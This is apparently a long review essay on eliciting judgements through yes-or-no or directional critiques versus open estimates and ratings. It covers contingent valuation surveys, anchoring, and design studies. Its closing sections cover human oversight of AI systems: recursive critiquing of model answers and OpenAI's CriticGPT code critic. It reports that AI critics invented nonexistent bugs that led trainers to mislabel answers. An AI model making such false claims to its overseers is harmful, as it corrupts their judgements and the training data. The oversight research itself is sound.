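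The students' answers show that the two methods can disagree, but not which is more accurate, because the report compares the critiques with other people's estimates, not with the facts. Green, Jacowitz and colleagues (1998), in *Referendum contingent valuation, anchoring, and willingness to pay for public goods*, included three factual questions that could test accuracy, about the height of the tallest redwood, car owners' petrol use and the rainfall at Mount Waialeale in Hawaii. They found that yes-or-no answers led to higher averages than open questions did, for facts as well as for prices, and attributed this to anchoring.

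Hanemann and Krosnick reanalysed the data and disagreed. They argue that when thresholds lie far apart, the average depends heavily on how the researcher calculates it, and that the usual method raises it. The table shows their recalculated averages, first for thresholds at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and then for all five sets of thresholds they tried.

| Quantity | True value | Average free estimate | Average from yes-or-no answers, centred thresholds | Range across five sets of thresholds |
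|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallest redwood | 366 | 491 | 316 | 246 to 579 |
| Petrol use | 56 | 63 | 47 | 37 to 59 |
| Rainfall | 451 | 188 | 157 | 80 to 260 |

With centred thresholds, the yes-or-no answers came closer to the truth for the redwood, and the free estimates came closer for the other two. Three questions are too few to show which method is more accurate, and the last column is more informative. The yes-or-no estimate of the redwood's height more than doubled depending on which thresholds the researchers kept. Hanemann and Krosnick point out that the yes-or-no average for rainfall was closer to the truth where it was significantly above the free estimate, but it was significantly above only with the two sets of thresholds that reached the 95th percentile. A researcher who doesn't already know the rainfall has no basis for choosing those sets over the others.

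Collective criticism should be less affected by this, because random thresholds cover the values between two or three fixed ones. The researcher still has to decide where the range ends, and the Ohio State answers suggest that this decision matters. Raising the upper limit would collect more answers about high numbers, where people are most inclined to believe the number they are shown.

No one seems to have repeated the jelly-bean experiment, but data exist for a similar comparison. According to Shape of Code's *Estimating quantities from several hundred to several thousand* (2022), Horton asked 196 people whether an image contained more or fewer dots than a randomly generated number, and then asked them to estimate the number of dots. Anyone with the data could run interval regression on the first answers and compare the result with the estimates. The sample is more than three times as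 large as the jelly-bean experiment's, so the comparison would at least narrow the interval for the gap between the two methods. It would have the same consistency problem, though, because people again gave their estimates second.

### Mosaic photographs and Tetris

The other two studies by Medlar and colleagues concern taste, which they designed the method for. The first used neural style transfer, in which a neural network redraws a photograph in the style of another picture. Thirty-one people judged whether the mosaic effect was too strong or too weak in 310 images. The estimated ideal for the setting that controls the effect was $10^{9.55}$, compared with a default of $10^{10}$.

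The default is about 2.8 times the estimated ideal, and the two values are 15% of the range apart on the study's logarithmic scale. This isn't strong evidence that the method works, because a setting picked at random would land at least as close to the default about 30% of the time if the default lies well inside the range. Even an exact match wouldn't have been strong evidence, because the default is a developer's choice. The critiques may have led to a better setting than the developer's, or to a worse one.

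To distinguish between these possibilities, the researcher could make two versions of each photograph, one with each setting, and ask new people which they prefer without telling them which is which. If 60% of people prefer one setting, a test with about 190 people, each making one choice, would have an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

In the second study, 50 people played 150 games of Tetris, and the estimated ideal delay before a piece dropped by a row was 314.70 milliseconds. Medlar and colleagues compared this with a baseline of 308.68 milliseconds derived from game scores. The 6-millisecond difference is about a third of the duration of one frame on an ordinary computer screen, so no player would notice it.

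This agreement is more impressive than the one for the photographs, because critiques and scores are different kinds of evidence. But it can't show that the critiques found the right delay, because a score measures how well someone plays, while the critiques were about how challenging she wants the game to be. A good player may score highly at a speed that bores her, so a disagreement wouldn't have shown that the critiques found the wrong delay either.

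Neither study included a condition in which people rated the images or games, so neither can show that critiques are better than ratings or easier to give. They do show that people can answer such questions about settings they have never heard of, and that the answers lead to usable values, although nobody has measured how accurate those values are.

Another study of style transfer, *Measuring Aesthetic Preferences of Neural Style Transfer* (2022), did include ratings. It collected 8,250 pairwise preferences on 75 images made with five configurations of the settings, compared them with rating scales, and found the pairwise preferences more precise. This is evidence against ratings for this kind of material, but not evidence for critiques, which give people no second mosaic to compare with. Pairwise preferences can rank the five configurations but, unlike critiques, they don't directly show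 that the best setting lies between two of them.

### The range of settings that people see

Food researchers have long asked people whether a drink is too sweet or not sweet enough, and they have found a bias that could affect both preference studies. In *Range bias in sensory evaluation* (1982), McBride had 24 tasters judge a flavoured milk drink to find the best amount of sweetener. When they tasted several samples together, the estimated best amount depended on the samples' range of sweetness. After McBride corrected for the range, the estimate almost matched the one from samples tasted one at a time.

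Each person who judged the beans saw one threshold, but the viewers judged an average of ten images each and the players three games. Someone who has just seen several heavily tiled photographs may find a moderately tiled one too plain, and that complaint would move the estimated ideal towards the middle of the range the researcher picked. Repeating the study with a shifted range would reveal this problem, because the estimated ideal should not move with the range.

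Experimenters can also reduce the bias in advance. In *Effects of stimulus range on judgments of sweetness intensity*, Conner, Land and Booth found that they could avoid it in tests of a lime drink by making the person's ideal the midpoint of the scale and choosing samples so that the average response fell near that midpoint. The equivalent for critiques is to choose a range that gets about half "too much" and half "too little" answers. A short pilot would be enough to find one.

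Another risk in the Tetris study is that each player's first answer restricted the delays she met afterwards, which is valid only if she wants the same delay in every game. Price surveys that ask a second yes-or-no question after the first have a similar problem. *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire* reports that the values behind the two answers are highly correlated but not identical, and that treating them as identical can severely distort the results. A Tetris player has another reason to change her mind, because she has had some practice by the third game.

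### Paid crowds

Medlar and colleagues have not tested the method on paid crowdsourcing platforms, which is a serious gap because large collections of preference data often come from them. Conference visitors who stop to look at a jar of beans are probably curious about it, but workers paid per answer have a reason to rush. When there are only two buttons, careless answers look the same as careful ones.

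Other researchers have put questions of this form to paid workers. *Interval Privacy* (2021) describes a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk that randomly assigned people to two groups. One group answered sensitive questions by saying whether their own value was above or below a random cut-off. This went on for up to three rounds, with each later cut-off chosen from the range that the previous answer had left open. The other group gave exact values.

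This design is a better one to copy than the jelly-bean experiment because it randomly assigned people to separate groups, which the jelly-bean experiment did not. Its subject matter is less suitable, though. The researchers wanted to let people reveal less about themselves, which may also make them answer more honestly, so a difference between the groups could come from honesty or from the ease of the question. Researchers also usually can't check who told the truth about sensitive facts. Asking about a jar of beans or an image full of dots would avoid both problems.

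Such an experiment would also need a way to catch careless workers. They are easy to spot when they give a free estimate of 12 or 40,000 beans, but not when they only answer "less". The researcher could ask everyone a question with an absurd threshold, such as whether the jar holds more or less than five beans, and exclude the workers who get it wrong. Half of those who click at random would still pass, so she would need several such questions. She should also leave these answers out of the regression, because the thresholds are so extreme. Each question takes up more of the worker's time, and the case for critiques depends largely on how little effort they take.

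## Survey evidence on yes-or-no prices and open questions

Economists have compared the two kinds of question on a much larger scale than the jelly-bean experiment. Governments want to know what flood defences or clean rivers are worth to the public, but nobody sells these things, so economists ask people directly. Some surveys ask people to name the most they would pay, which is a direct estimate. Others state a price and ask whether people would pay it. A "no" puts an upper limit on someone's value, much as "too long" does for a length, so the same statistics apply.

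### Four ways to ask for a price

| Format | What the interviewer asks | What the answer gives |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What is the most you would pay?" | An amount |
| Single yes-or-no question | "Would you pay £100?" | One limit |
| Yes-or-no with a follow-up | "£200?" after a yes, "£50?" after a no | Usually a narrower range |
| Iterative bidding | Further rounds, then "What is the most you would pay?" | An amount, named after several prices |

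*Elicitation and truncation effects in contingent valuation studies* (Bateman, Langford and colleagues, 1995) compared open questions, single yes-or-no questions and iterative bidding. In 1991, interviewers questioned nearly 2,900 people on the Norfolk Broads, an English wetland at risk of flooding from the sea. They asked 862 people how much extra tax they would pay over the coming year to prevent the flooding. They asked about 2,000 others whether they would pay anything, and asked those who said yes whether they would pay a given price, one of eight between £1 and £500. For two more rounds, they doubled the price after each yes or halved it after each no, then asked for the most the person would pay.

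The open answers averaged £67, while the first yes-or-no answers implied £140. The gap is wider when medians are compared, because the £140 is essentially a median under the curve that Bateman and colleagues fitted, and the median open answer was only £30. At the end of the bidding, the people who had given those yes-or-no answers named maximums that averaged £75.

The answers to the open question varied widely and were hard to predict, so Bateman and colleagues conclude that people were very unsure how to answer it. Income, membership of an environmental group and a liking for the scenery together explained only about 5% of the variation. A few people named amounts as high as five times what they spent in a year on all recreation and environmental causes. Leaving out the highest 5% of answers reduced the average from £67 to £47.

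But income predicted the open answers, as it should if people were considering what they could afford, and did not significantly predict the yes-or-no answers. In a review of earlier comparisons, however, Hanemann and Krosnick found four studies in which people's incomes and attitudes predicted the yes-or-no answers better, and three in which they predicted neither format's answers consistently better.

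Their own survey did not settle the matter. Interviewers telephoned about 3,000 adults in Ohio about a plan to clean up polluted rivers. The average from the yes-or-no answers was more than three times the average from the open question. Yet both sets of answers looked sensible, because with either format people offered more if they had higher incomes, cared more about the environment or heard that the plan covered three rivers instead of one.

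### When the open question gives higher values

Open questions sometimes give a higher figure than yes-or-no questions. In *Consequentiality, Elicitation Formats, and the Willingness-To-Pay for Green Electricity*, Andor, Frondel and Horvath (2020) analysed answers from 6,092 German household heads about the surcharge that funds renewable energy, then 6.17 cents per kilowatt-hour. About half named the largest increase they would accept, and the others said yes or no to an increase of 1, 2 or 4 cents. To compare the groups, the researchers randomly matched each open answer with one of these increases and counted the answer as a yes if it was at least that large. By this measure, 54% of the open group accepted, against 45% of the yes-or-no group.

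They also asked how likely it was that such surveys influence policy. The table separates people who answered "very unlikely" from everyone else.

| Increase | Influence very unlikely: yes-or-no | Influence very unlikely: open | Everyone else: yes-or-no | Everyone else: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 32% | 53% | 67% | 82% |
| 2 cents | 22% | 43% | 61% | 67% |
| 4 cents | 13% | 23% | 49% | 41% |

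After adjusting for age, income and other characteristics, Andor and colleagues estimated a gap between the formats of 20 percentage points among people who thought the survey very unlikely to have any influence, and less than 7 points among the rest. This suggests that the formats agree better when people believe their answers matter. However, the smaller gap is an average of differences in opposite directions. Among those who thought the survey might matter, acceptance in the open format was 15 points higher at 1 cent and 8 points lower at 4 cents. The Ohio State students' answers to factual questions showed a similar pattern. If some people gave little attention to the price in the yes-or-no format, acceptance in that format would fall too slowly as the price rises.

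Belief in the survey's influence was also not randomly assigned, so people who believed in it may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. Andor and colleagues told a random half of the sample that policymakers would see the results, but this increased belief only slightly. The high open answers remain puzzling. Everyone had read about the 6.17-cent surcharge before answering, and people who had to come up with their own number may have relied on that figure.

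*Beyond the single binary choice format for eliciting willingness to accept* (Fanghella, Fezzi and colleagues, 2025) reports a field study that asked people what compensation they would accept for a wind farm in their municipality. Again, the open answers did not match the single yes-or-no answers, even when the researchers used a version of the open question designed to encourage honesty.

### Anchoring

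A price can influence both the yes-or-no answer and any estimate that follows. Green and colleagues measured both effects among visitors to the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco. They asked the factual questions about redwoods, petrol and rainfall, and also what visitors would pay to save 50,000 seabirds a year from oil spills and to reduce car accidents in California. One group gave only open answers. Five other groups first judged a number between the 25th and 95th percentiles of those answers.

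Visitors who had first considered paying $5 for the seabirds then offered $20 on average, and those who had considered $400 offered $143. One explanation is that people avoid moving to an answer that feels extreme. In an experiment in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018), participants were less likely to move at least 6 units from a starting number when 6 was the most they could move than when they could move up to 15.

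A directional critique depends on the yes-or-no answer, which also shifted. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions*, give the figures across all five questions:

- Only 4.3% of the open answers were above the highest number that Green and colleagues used, but 21.6% of the visitors who saw that number judged it too low.
- At the other end, 21.5% of the open answers were below the lowest number, but only 15.8% of the visitors who saw it judged it too high.

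Both shifts raise the estimated average, so they don't cancel out. Kahneman and colleagues attribute the larger shift at the top to these quantities having a lower limit of zero and no upper limit. If critiques of the puncture instructions showed the same pattern, the estimated ideal length would be too high.

As with the factual questions, the effect on the average depends on how it is calculated. Green and colleagues' main method gave yes-or-no averages about four times the open averages for the two causes. Hanemann and Krosnick's recalculation with centred thresholds gave yes-or-no averages below the open ones, at $33 against $64 for the seabirds and $27 against $98 for the accidents. The shares at each number are better evidence of anchoring because they don't depend on the method of averaging.

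### Agreeing by default and answering strategically

Some people may say yes to whatever an interviewer proposes. This raises the estimated value in a price survey, but in a critique the direction of the error depends on the question's wording. Suppose readers' ideal lengths centre on 500 words with a spread of 100, and one reader in five says yes to anything. Half of the readers will then say yes to "Was it too long?" at about 468 words and to "Was it too short?" at about 532, a 64-word difference that comes entirely from the wording.

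Hanemann and Krosnick's check on the Ohio State students would detect the habit here, because the two shares of yes answers would add up to 120%. A researcher can also ask "Was it too long or too short?", though some people then pick whichever option they heard last. In the Ohio telephone survey, interviewers therefore asked some people whether they would vote "for or against" the plan and others "against or for" it.

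Strategic answering means choosing an answer for its effect rather than its truth. Suppose a reader wants 400 words but suspects that the developer's estimate is near 600. She is shown 380 words, which is slightly too short for her. If she says "too short", she pushes the estimate up a little, away from what she wants. If she says "too long", she pulls it down about 70 times as hard, assuming the spread is fixed at 100. The dishonest critique serves her better, and the developer can't tell from her answer that it is dishonest.

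Asking for reasons can expose some strategic answers. In the Norfolk survey, 131 people in the open group refused to pay anything. Almost 40% of them mentioned their income or existing commitments, while almost 25% said that someone else, such as the government, should pay. The first reason suggests that people could not afford the scheme, and the second suggests that they valued it but hoped to get it for free. A panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, which advised the US government on such surveys, recommended asking people why they had voted yes or no.

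### The case for yes-or-no questions

The same panel recommended yes-or-no questions in the form of a vote on a tax, partly because people are familiar with such choices. They seldom have to come up with a price themselves, but they often accept or refuse one in shops, and many have voted in referendums.

The other reason is that under certain conditions an honest answer is also the most useful one for the person who gives it. Carson and Hanemann set out the theory. Suppose a resident believes that her answer may affect whether a flood scheme goes ahead, that everyone will have to pay if it does, and that the stated £50 is the real, take-it-or-leave-it price. If the scheme is worth £80 to her, answering yes makes it more likely that she gets it for £50. If it is worth £30, answering no makes it less likely that she has to pay more than it is worth to her.

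An open question lacks this protection. If the scheme is worth £30 to her but she expects it to cost her £50, her best answer is the lowest she can give, usually zero, because that does most to stop it. If it is worth £80 to her, her best answer depends on how she thinks the government will use the figures. She may exaggerate if she expects it to compare the average answer with the cost, or understate if she expects it to charge more to those who offer more. The theory also fits Carson and Hanemann's observation that open questions attract many zeros but few other very small amounts.

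By the same theory, follow-up questions undermine honesty. If the resident accepts £50 and the interviewer then asks about £100, she learns that £50 was not the real price. She may think that the government is haggling, or answer as if the price were some average of the two. In Norfolk, people were reluctant to accept double an amount they had just agreed to, whether that amount was small or large.

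Kahneman and colleagues reply that strategic answering cannot be the main explanation for the gap between formats. Green and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked visitors about the height of a redwood, which the visitors had nothing to gain by lying about. If anchoring produces the gap for trees, it probably produces much of the gap for seabirds too. This is a good argument against using the price gap as evidence of strategic answers, but it doesn't show that nobody answers strategically when money is involved.

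The German results don't fit the theory neatly either. If people who thought the survey might matter gave honest yes-or-no answers, they would still have reasons under the theory to distort their open answers, so the theory doesn't predict a smaller gap. Few comparisons include a real payment to check against. Hanemann and Krosnick's review mentions one, about a book, in which the open answers were closer to what people paid. In two recreation studies, however, the yes-or-no answers were closer to values estimated from people's travel costs.

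### How the first price affects the final answer

In Norfolk, iterative bidding only partly achieved its purpose of letting people correct a badly chosen first price. Bateman and colleagues' fitted equation implies that doubling the first price raised the final amount by about 30%, and that someone who started at £500 would give a final amount about ten times that of a similar person who started at £1.

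Burone and Leitner (2025), in *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*, tested whether this also happens with health, since people might be expected to have clearer views about health than about wetlands. They ran an online experiment in Spain and kept 1,184 people after removing careless or unsuitable answers. Each person chose between their present life and one with perfect health but less to spend. The first offer cut their spending by 12.5%, 25% or 50%, chosen at random. The second offered a larger or smaller cut, depending on their first answer. An open question then asked for the largest cut they would accept.

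The starting offer affected people's answers throughout. Among those who started at 12.5%, 46% would accept a cut of more than 25%, compared with 60% of those who started at 25% and 69% of those who started at 50%. In the open answers, people who started at 12.5% would give up about 7 percentage points less of their spending than those who started at 25%, and people who started at 50% about 10 points more. So raising the starting offer from 12.5% to 50% raised the final answers by about 44% of that increase. The second offer had no clear effect of its own.

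The high starting offer had less influence on people with a university education and, as the Ohio State results would suggest, on those who could picture the healthier life clearly.

Nearly a third of the participants initially gave an open answer outside the limits set by their yes-or-no answers. People therefore don't always make an estimate fit an earlier critique, which slightly weakens the objection to the order of questions in the jelly-bean study. But the first number can still influence the estimate of someone who ignores the limits.

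### What random thresholds and corrections can repair

When researchers assign prices at random, the groups shown different prices are similar on average, so they can attribute differences in acceptance to the prices. Random assignment also let Burone and Leitner detect the influence of the starting offer. But it can't separate a sensible response to a price from anchoring on it. Green and colleagues could tell that the highest number had swayed visitors only because a separate group had answered an open question.

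Random assignment also adds some chance error. *Referendum contingent valuation estimates* shows that which questionnaires happen to get which prices can change the result. A larger sample reduces this error but does not affect anchoring.

Parsons and Myers (2017) argue that accurate values depend on good data about high prices, which many studies leave out. When Bateman and colleagues ignored any value above the highest price, their estimate of the average was £112 with prices up to £500, £84 with prices up to £200 and £59 with prices up to £100. An estimate that is essentially a median stayed between £142 and £150 throughout. A median is therefore safer if the researcher is unsure about the top of the price range, although anchoring can distort it too.

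Starting-point bias is hard to detect and correct statistically. A common test checks whether people who saw different sets of prices gave different values, after allowing for everything else in the model. Using simulations, Veronesi, Alberini and Cooper (2005) found in *Detecting Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous-Choice Contingent Valuation Surveys* that this test often misses real bias and tends to pick up errors in the assumed distribution of values instead. Burone and Leitner can estimate what each person would have said after a different starting offer, but they can't identify which offer, if any, would have revealed the true value, and they question whether one exists. They therefore calculate results under all three starting offers and check which conclusions hold. Researchers could also use this more modest approach for critiques.

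### From prices to other judgements

The same form of question can be used for other subjects, with the same risks from unsettled opinions, leading wording and a badly chosen range, but the incentives mostly don't carry over. A reader who wants shorter puncture instructions won't be taxed to provide them, so she has less reason to pretend that she doesn't care. But she also lacks the incentive to answer truthfully that a take-it-or-leave-it vote provides, because the developer will combine her answer with others to choose a new length rather than simply adopt or reject the one she saw. This is why the reader who wanted 400 words could gain by lying.

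People also don't have an ideal price in the way they have an ideal length for instructions. Someone who would pay £50 for a scheme finds £10 a bargain. Her yes to £10 shows that the scheme is worth at least that much to her, whereas an answer of "too short" shows that she would like the instructions better if they were longer.

Money may also be an unusually hard test for direct estimates. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 1,441 museum visitors judged 37 public issues, some by naming amounts of money and others on rating scales. Differences between the issues explained only 4% of the variation in the amounts, compared with 8% to 16% for the ratings. When the researchers replaced each person's answers with ranks, the figures rose to 23% for money and 26% to 28% for ratings. People broadly agreed on which issues mattered more, but they named very different amounts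 for similar levels of concern. People may differ less when they estimate a number of words or minutes.

A yes-or-no price survey has to tell people the price, but a design study can let them experience a setting without telling them its value. In Medlar and colleagues' study, Tetris players judged how fast the pieces fell without being given a figure in milliseconds, so they had no number to take as a hint.

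## Experiments on checking exam answers and computer code

Exam answers can be checked against an answer key, and a researcher can plant a bug in a program and see who finds it. Price surveys seldom allow such a check, because nobody can look up what a wetland is worth to a particular person. They can show that two kinds of question produce different answers, but seldom which is closer to the truth. Researchers have used both exam questions and code to test written critiques. Some experiments examine how well people do when they criticise other people's answers, and others examine how reading a critique first affects people's judgments.

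### Criticising answers and criticising critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, asked how people could supervise AI systems that outperform them at a task. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. The researchers suspected that checking a critique is easier still, because the critic has already found the steps that matter, much as a manager can assess a subordinate's report without redoing the work.

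They recruited 32 graduates, most of them experienced full-time annotators, and used 64 multiple-choice questions from each of five kinds of Chinese exam. The annotators rotated through three jobs, with up to 20 minutes per question:

1. Answer the question and explain the reasoning.
2. Read two explained answers, write a critique of them, and give an answer.
3. Read the two answers and two critiques of them, write a critique of the critiques, and give an answer.

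Critics could reject both answers and give a third. The last two columns of the table list the figures for the three jobs in order.

| Exam | Answering | Critiquing answers | Critiquing critiques | Minutes per question | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.29% | 82.50% | 90.62% | 14.6, 14.6, 15.5 | 3.2, 3.9, 4.0 |
| English reading | 49.11% | 58.13% | 60.94% | 18.4, 17.0, 15.8 | 3.1, 3.3, 3.5 |
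| Chinese reading | 71.56% | 78.65% | 84.38% | 17.8, 13.9, 10.3 | 3.8, 4.0, 4.1 |
| Visual puzzles | 65.00% | 75.00% | 79.69% | 16.7, 16.0, 15.0 | 3.9, 4.2, 4.3 |
| Civil service | 69.69% | 84.38% | 85.94% | 16.3, 15.5, 12.6 | 3.8, 4.0, 4.0 |

Accuracy rose at every step. Critics had more to read than the people who answered from scratch, yet they usually finished sooner and felt more confident in the result. For two of the exams, Wen and colleagues added a fourth job, criticising critiques of critiques, and accuracy rose again, to 93.75% in mathematics and 67.19% in English.

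Some of these steps are small. Each of the 64 questions is worth about 1.6 percentage points, so the gain in English from critiquing answers to critiquing critiques is less than two questions.

### Spending the same effort on a vote

The times in the table cover only the last person's work. A critique of critiques depends on five pieces of work: two answers, two critiques and the final critique. Wen and colleagues compared it with two other ways to use the same effort, which were taking the most common of five separate answers and taking the majority verdict from three critiques of two answers.

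| Exam | Vote of answers | Vote of critiques | One critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 81.81% | 86.61% | 90.62% |
| English reading | 55.80% | 60.78% | 60.94% |
| Chinese reading | 79.69% | 84.38% | 84.38% |
| Visual puzzles | 78.12% | 77.08% | 79.69% |
| Civil service | 83.59% | 84.90% | 85.94% |

Most of the advantage disappears. In mathematics, a critique of critiques beats answering by 9 points, down from 24. In the civil-service exam, the lead falls from 16 points to just over 2, or about one and a half questions out of 64. In Chinese reading, a critique of critiques does no better than a vote among first-level critiques.

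The first level of critique compares more favourably with voting. A single critique depends on only three pieces of work, yet it was slightly more accurate than a vote of five answers in mathematics, English and the civil-service exam, and slightly less accurate in the other two. A vote of three answers would match the critique in amount of work, and would normally do worse than a vote of five. So critiquing with three people's work seems to be about as accurate as voting with five people's.

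Counting every piece of work as equal is fair for mathematics, where all three jobs took about 15 minutes. It understates the advantage of critiques in Chinese reading, where the whole chain took about 74 minutes and five separate answers would have taken 89 minutes.

The annotators also did more than pick the most common choice among the two answers and two critiques. In mathematics, that method would have been right 81.25% of the time, while the annotators, who read the answers and critiques and thought about them, were right 90.62% of the time.

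### What the critics had in front of them

The rise from answering to critiquing may have little to do with criticism. The critic saw two worked solutions before solving the problem herself. If the solutions disagreed, she knew where to look for a mistake, and if she was stuck, she could adopt the more convincing one. A group that read the same two solutions and answered without writing a critique would have separated these benefits from the effect of criticising.

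*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) suggests that showing people candidate answers can by itself make them considerably more accurate. On questions where a model had low confidence, people who saw its top two answers were 17.4 points more accurate than unassisted people when the model was right. When the model was wrong, they were only 5.3 points more accurate, and that gain could be due to chance.

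No one in the exam study gave ratings either. The researchers could have had another group score each solution from 1 to 5 and taken the higher-scoring solution as that group's choice. This would still have favoured the critics somewhat, because a rater who gives both solutions a 1 has no way to supply the right answer. The study compares critiquing with answering from scratch, so it isn't much help to a researcher deciding between critiques and ratings.

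### Criticising an AI's answers

Wen and colleagues then replaced the human writers with two language models from the Qwen2.5 family, one about ten times the size of the other. They chose harder mathematics questions and a harder English exam, on which the models beat the annotators. The models wrote the answers, the critiques and the critiques of critiques, and the same annotators judged each level.

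| Exam and model | People working alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.75% | 53.12% | 56.25% | 54.69% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.75% | 68.75% | 70.31% | 65.62% |
| English, smaller model | 34.38% | 59.38% | 67.19% | 64.06% |
| English, larger model | 34.38% | 67.19% | 64.06% | 71.88% |

In ten of the twelve cases, people were more accurate than the AI output they had just read, by up to 8.6 points. This is encouraging because people who could not match the model on their own could still improve on its output. In the other two cases, both in English, they were less accurate than the model.

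The results give less support to the idea that each level is easier than the one before. At the third level, accuracy fell by one to three questions in three of the four settings. In the fourth setting, it fell at the second level and then rose by five questions at the third. Changes this small may be due to chance, but they give no reason to add a third level. Annotators' confidence was not a reliable guide to their accuracy. With the smaller model in English, they became very slightly more confident at the third level as their accuracy dropped.

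The choice of questions also helped the critics. Wen and colleagues left out every question that the model always got right or always got wrong, so a critic would often see a right answer beside a wrong one. Supervision matters most on questions that the model always gets wrong, where a critic would see two wrong answers, possibly with the same mistake.

When the researchers used models as critics, they separated the results by how many of the two answers the critic read were right. A mid-sized Qwen model ended up with the right answer 98.4% of the time when both were right, 55.5% when one was, and 1.1% when neither was. People may be better at rejecting two wrong answers, and the same breakdown for the human critics would show whether they are, and by how much.

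### Finding bugs in ChatGPT's code

OpenAI trained models to describe the flaws in summaries and reported in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) that people found flaws much more often when they could read these critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to computer code and to OpenAI's own training data. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that quoted lines from a program and commented on what was wrong with them. AI models have improved greatly since then, so the study is now more useful for understanding the people who took part than for judging what an AI critic can find.

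McAleese and colleagues used two sets of faulty programs, mostly short pieces of Python that ChatGPT had written:

- **Inserted bugs.** Contractors edited a working answer to add a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also ran an AI critic on the result and were supposed to keep only bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts.
- **Natural bugs.** These were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which an earlier contractor had noticed and marked down.

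Other contractors then reviewed the programs. They came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and could run the code and look things up. The median critique took about 50 minutes.

Contractors compared the critiques four at a time. They did not know who or what had written each one, but they had a description of the known bug. They rated each critique on a seven-point scale for whether it included that bug, whether it missed anything serious, whether it contained trivial or false complaints, and how good it was overall.

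On inserted bugs, they preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues plot the detection rates in a chart and don't state them as figures, but they describe the gap as substantial, both for CriticGPT and for ordinary ChatGPT. On natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 62.8% of the time. (The 63% in OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the company's announcement of the work, is a different comparison, between CriticGPT and ChatGPT.)

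The lower figure for natural bugs is probably more relevant, since trainers mostly deal with mistakes nobody planted. If anything, the set of natural bugs favoured people, because a person had already caught every bug in it.

McAleese and colleagues read some of the human critiques and found that they had lost mainly because people made fewer comments. People also sometimes didn't know the software library, and some of the planted bugs were hard. Even skilled people with most of an hour to spend on a short program missed problems, so a written critique probably doesn't record everything wrong with an answer.

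Two contractors often disagreed over which of two critiques was better when they had no known bug to refer to, and agreed considerably more when they had one. Asking for critiques therefore doesn't remove the problem of unreliable judgements, because somebody still has to judge the critiques and may find that no easier than rating the original answer.

### Invented bugs

CriticGPT and ChatGPT both reported nonexistent bugs far more often than people did. They also made more trivial complaints than people, although CriticGPT did both less often than ChatGPT.

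The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to include both the real bug and a false one. McAleese and colleagues generated 28 critiques of each program and chose among them with a score they could adjust to favour longer or shorter critiques, which let them control the balance between catching real bugs and inventing false ones. They didn't know which balance would be best for training, because finding out would have meant collecting a separate set of training data for each one.

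Contractors also worked in teams with CriticGPT. Each contractor started with its comments already filled in and could keep, edit or delete them, or add more. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added any. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, and they contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's but more than critiques by unaided people. Readers preferred the team critiques to unaided ones 60.4% of the time, about the same rate as for CriticGPT alone. The contractors helped mainly by removing false claims.

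Checking a critique is useful only if the person can recognise a false claim. According to OpenAI, trainers sometimes labelled answers wrongly after reading critiques that described bugs that did not exist. They would not have made this mistake without seeing the critique.

### Errors in "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated as flawless. Most of it wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, the researchers asked people to review the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers said CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated answers that the first had called flawless, without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

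This is the study's most direct evidence that critiques reveal what ratings miss, and it included hundreds of errors. But the two percentages have different denominators, since the 24% is a share of the answers CriticGPT flagged and the 6% is a share of all answers rated flawless. If CriticGPT flagged half of those answers, its confirmed problems would be 12% of the total. The 24% also depends on people who had just read an argument that the answer was bad. Some of them will have seen a real error they would otherwise have missed, and others may have been persuaded of an error that wasn't there.

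McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques help people identify correct code, using problems from programming competitions. They gave contractors two solutions, one that had passed the competition's tests and one that had failed, and 20 minutes to decide which was which without running the code. An early version of the critic supplied a critique of each solution. The critiques made no significant difference to how often the contractors chose correctly.

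McAleese and colleagues suggest that the problems were too hard for the critic. They had to generate many solutions to very difficult problems to find pairs that contractors couldn't easily tell apart, and the critic missed the bugs in these solutions. A stronger critic might well have helped. Still, reading critiques had no clear benefit in the one part of the study that measured whether people reached the right verdict.

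### AI code review since 2024

OpenAI later built code review into its products. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that the CriticGPT work shaped their methods but was not suitable for practical use. Their reviewer can read a project's entire code and run it, while earlier tools were usually given only the changed lines. They found that this access helped the reviewer catch more critical bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

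They also chose to miss some real bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They weigh what a comment is likely to save against what it is likely to cost. If $p$ is the chance that the comment is correct, $S$ the saving from catching a real bug, $V$ the cost of checking the comment and $F$ the damage from a false alarm, the comment is worth

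$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

Suppose that catching a real bug saves a developer 30 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10 on needless changes. A comment with a 60% chance of being correct then saves 18 − 5 − 4 = 9 minutes on average. At 30%, the result is 9 − 5 − 7 = −3 minutes, so the reviewer should leave the comment out. The break-even point is 37.5%. The same calculation applies to human critics, whose complaints also take time to check.

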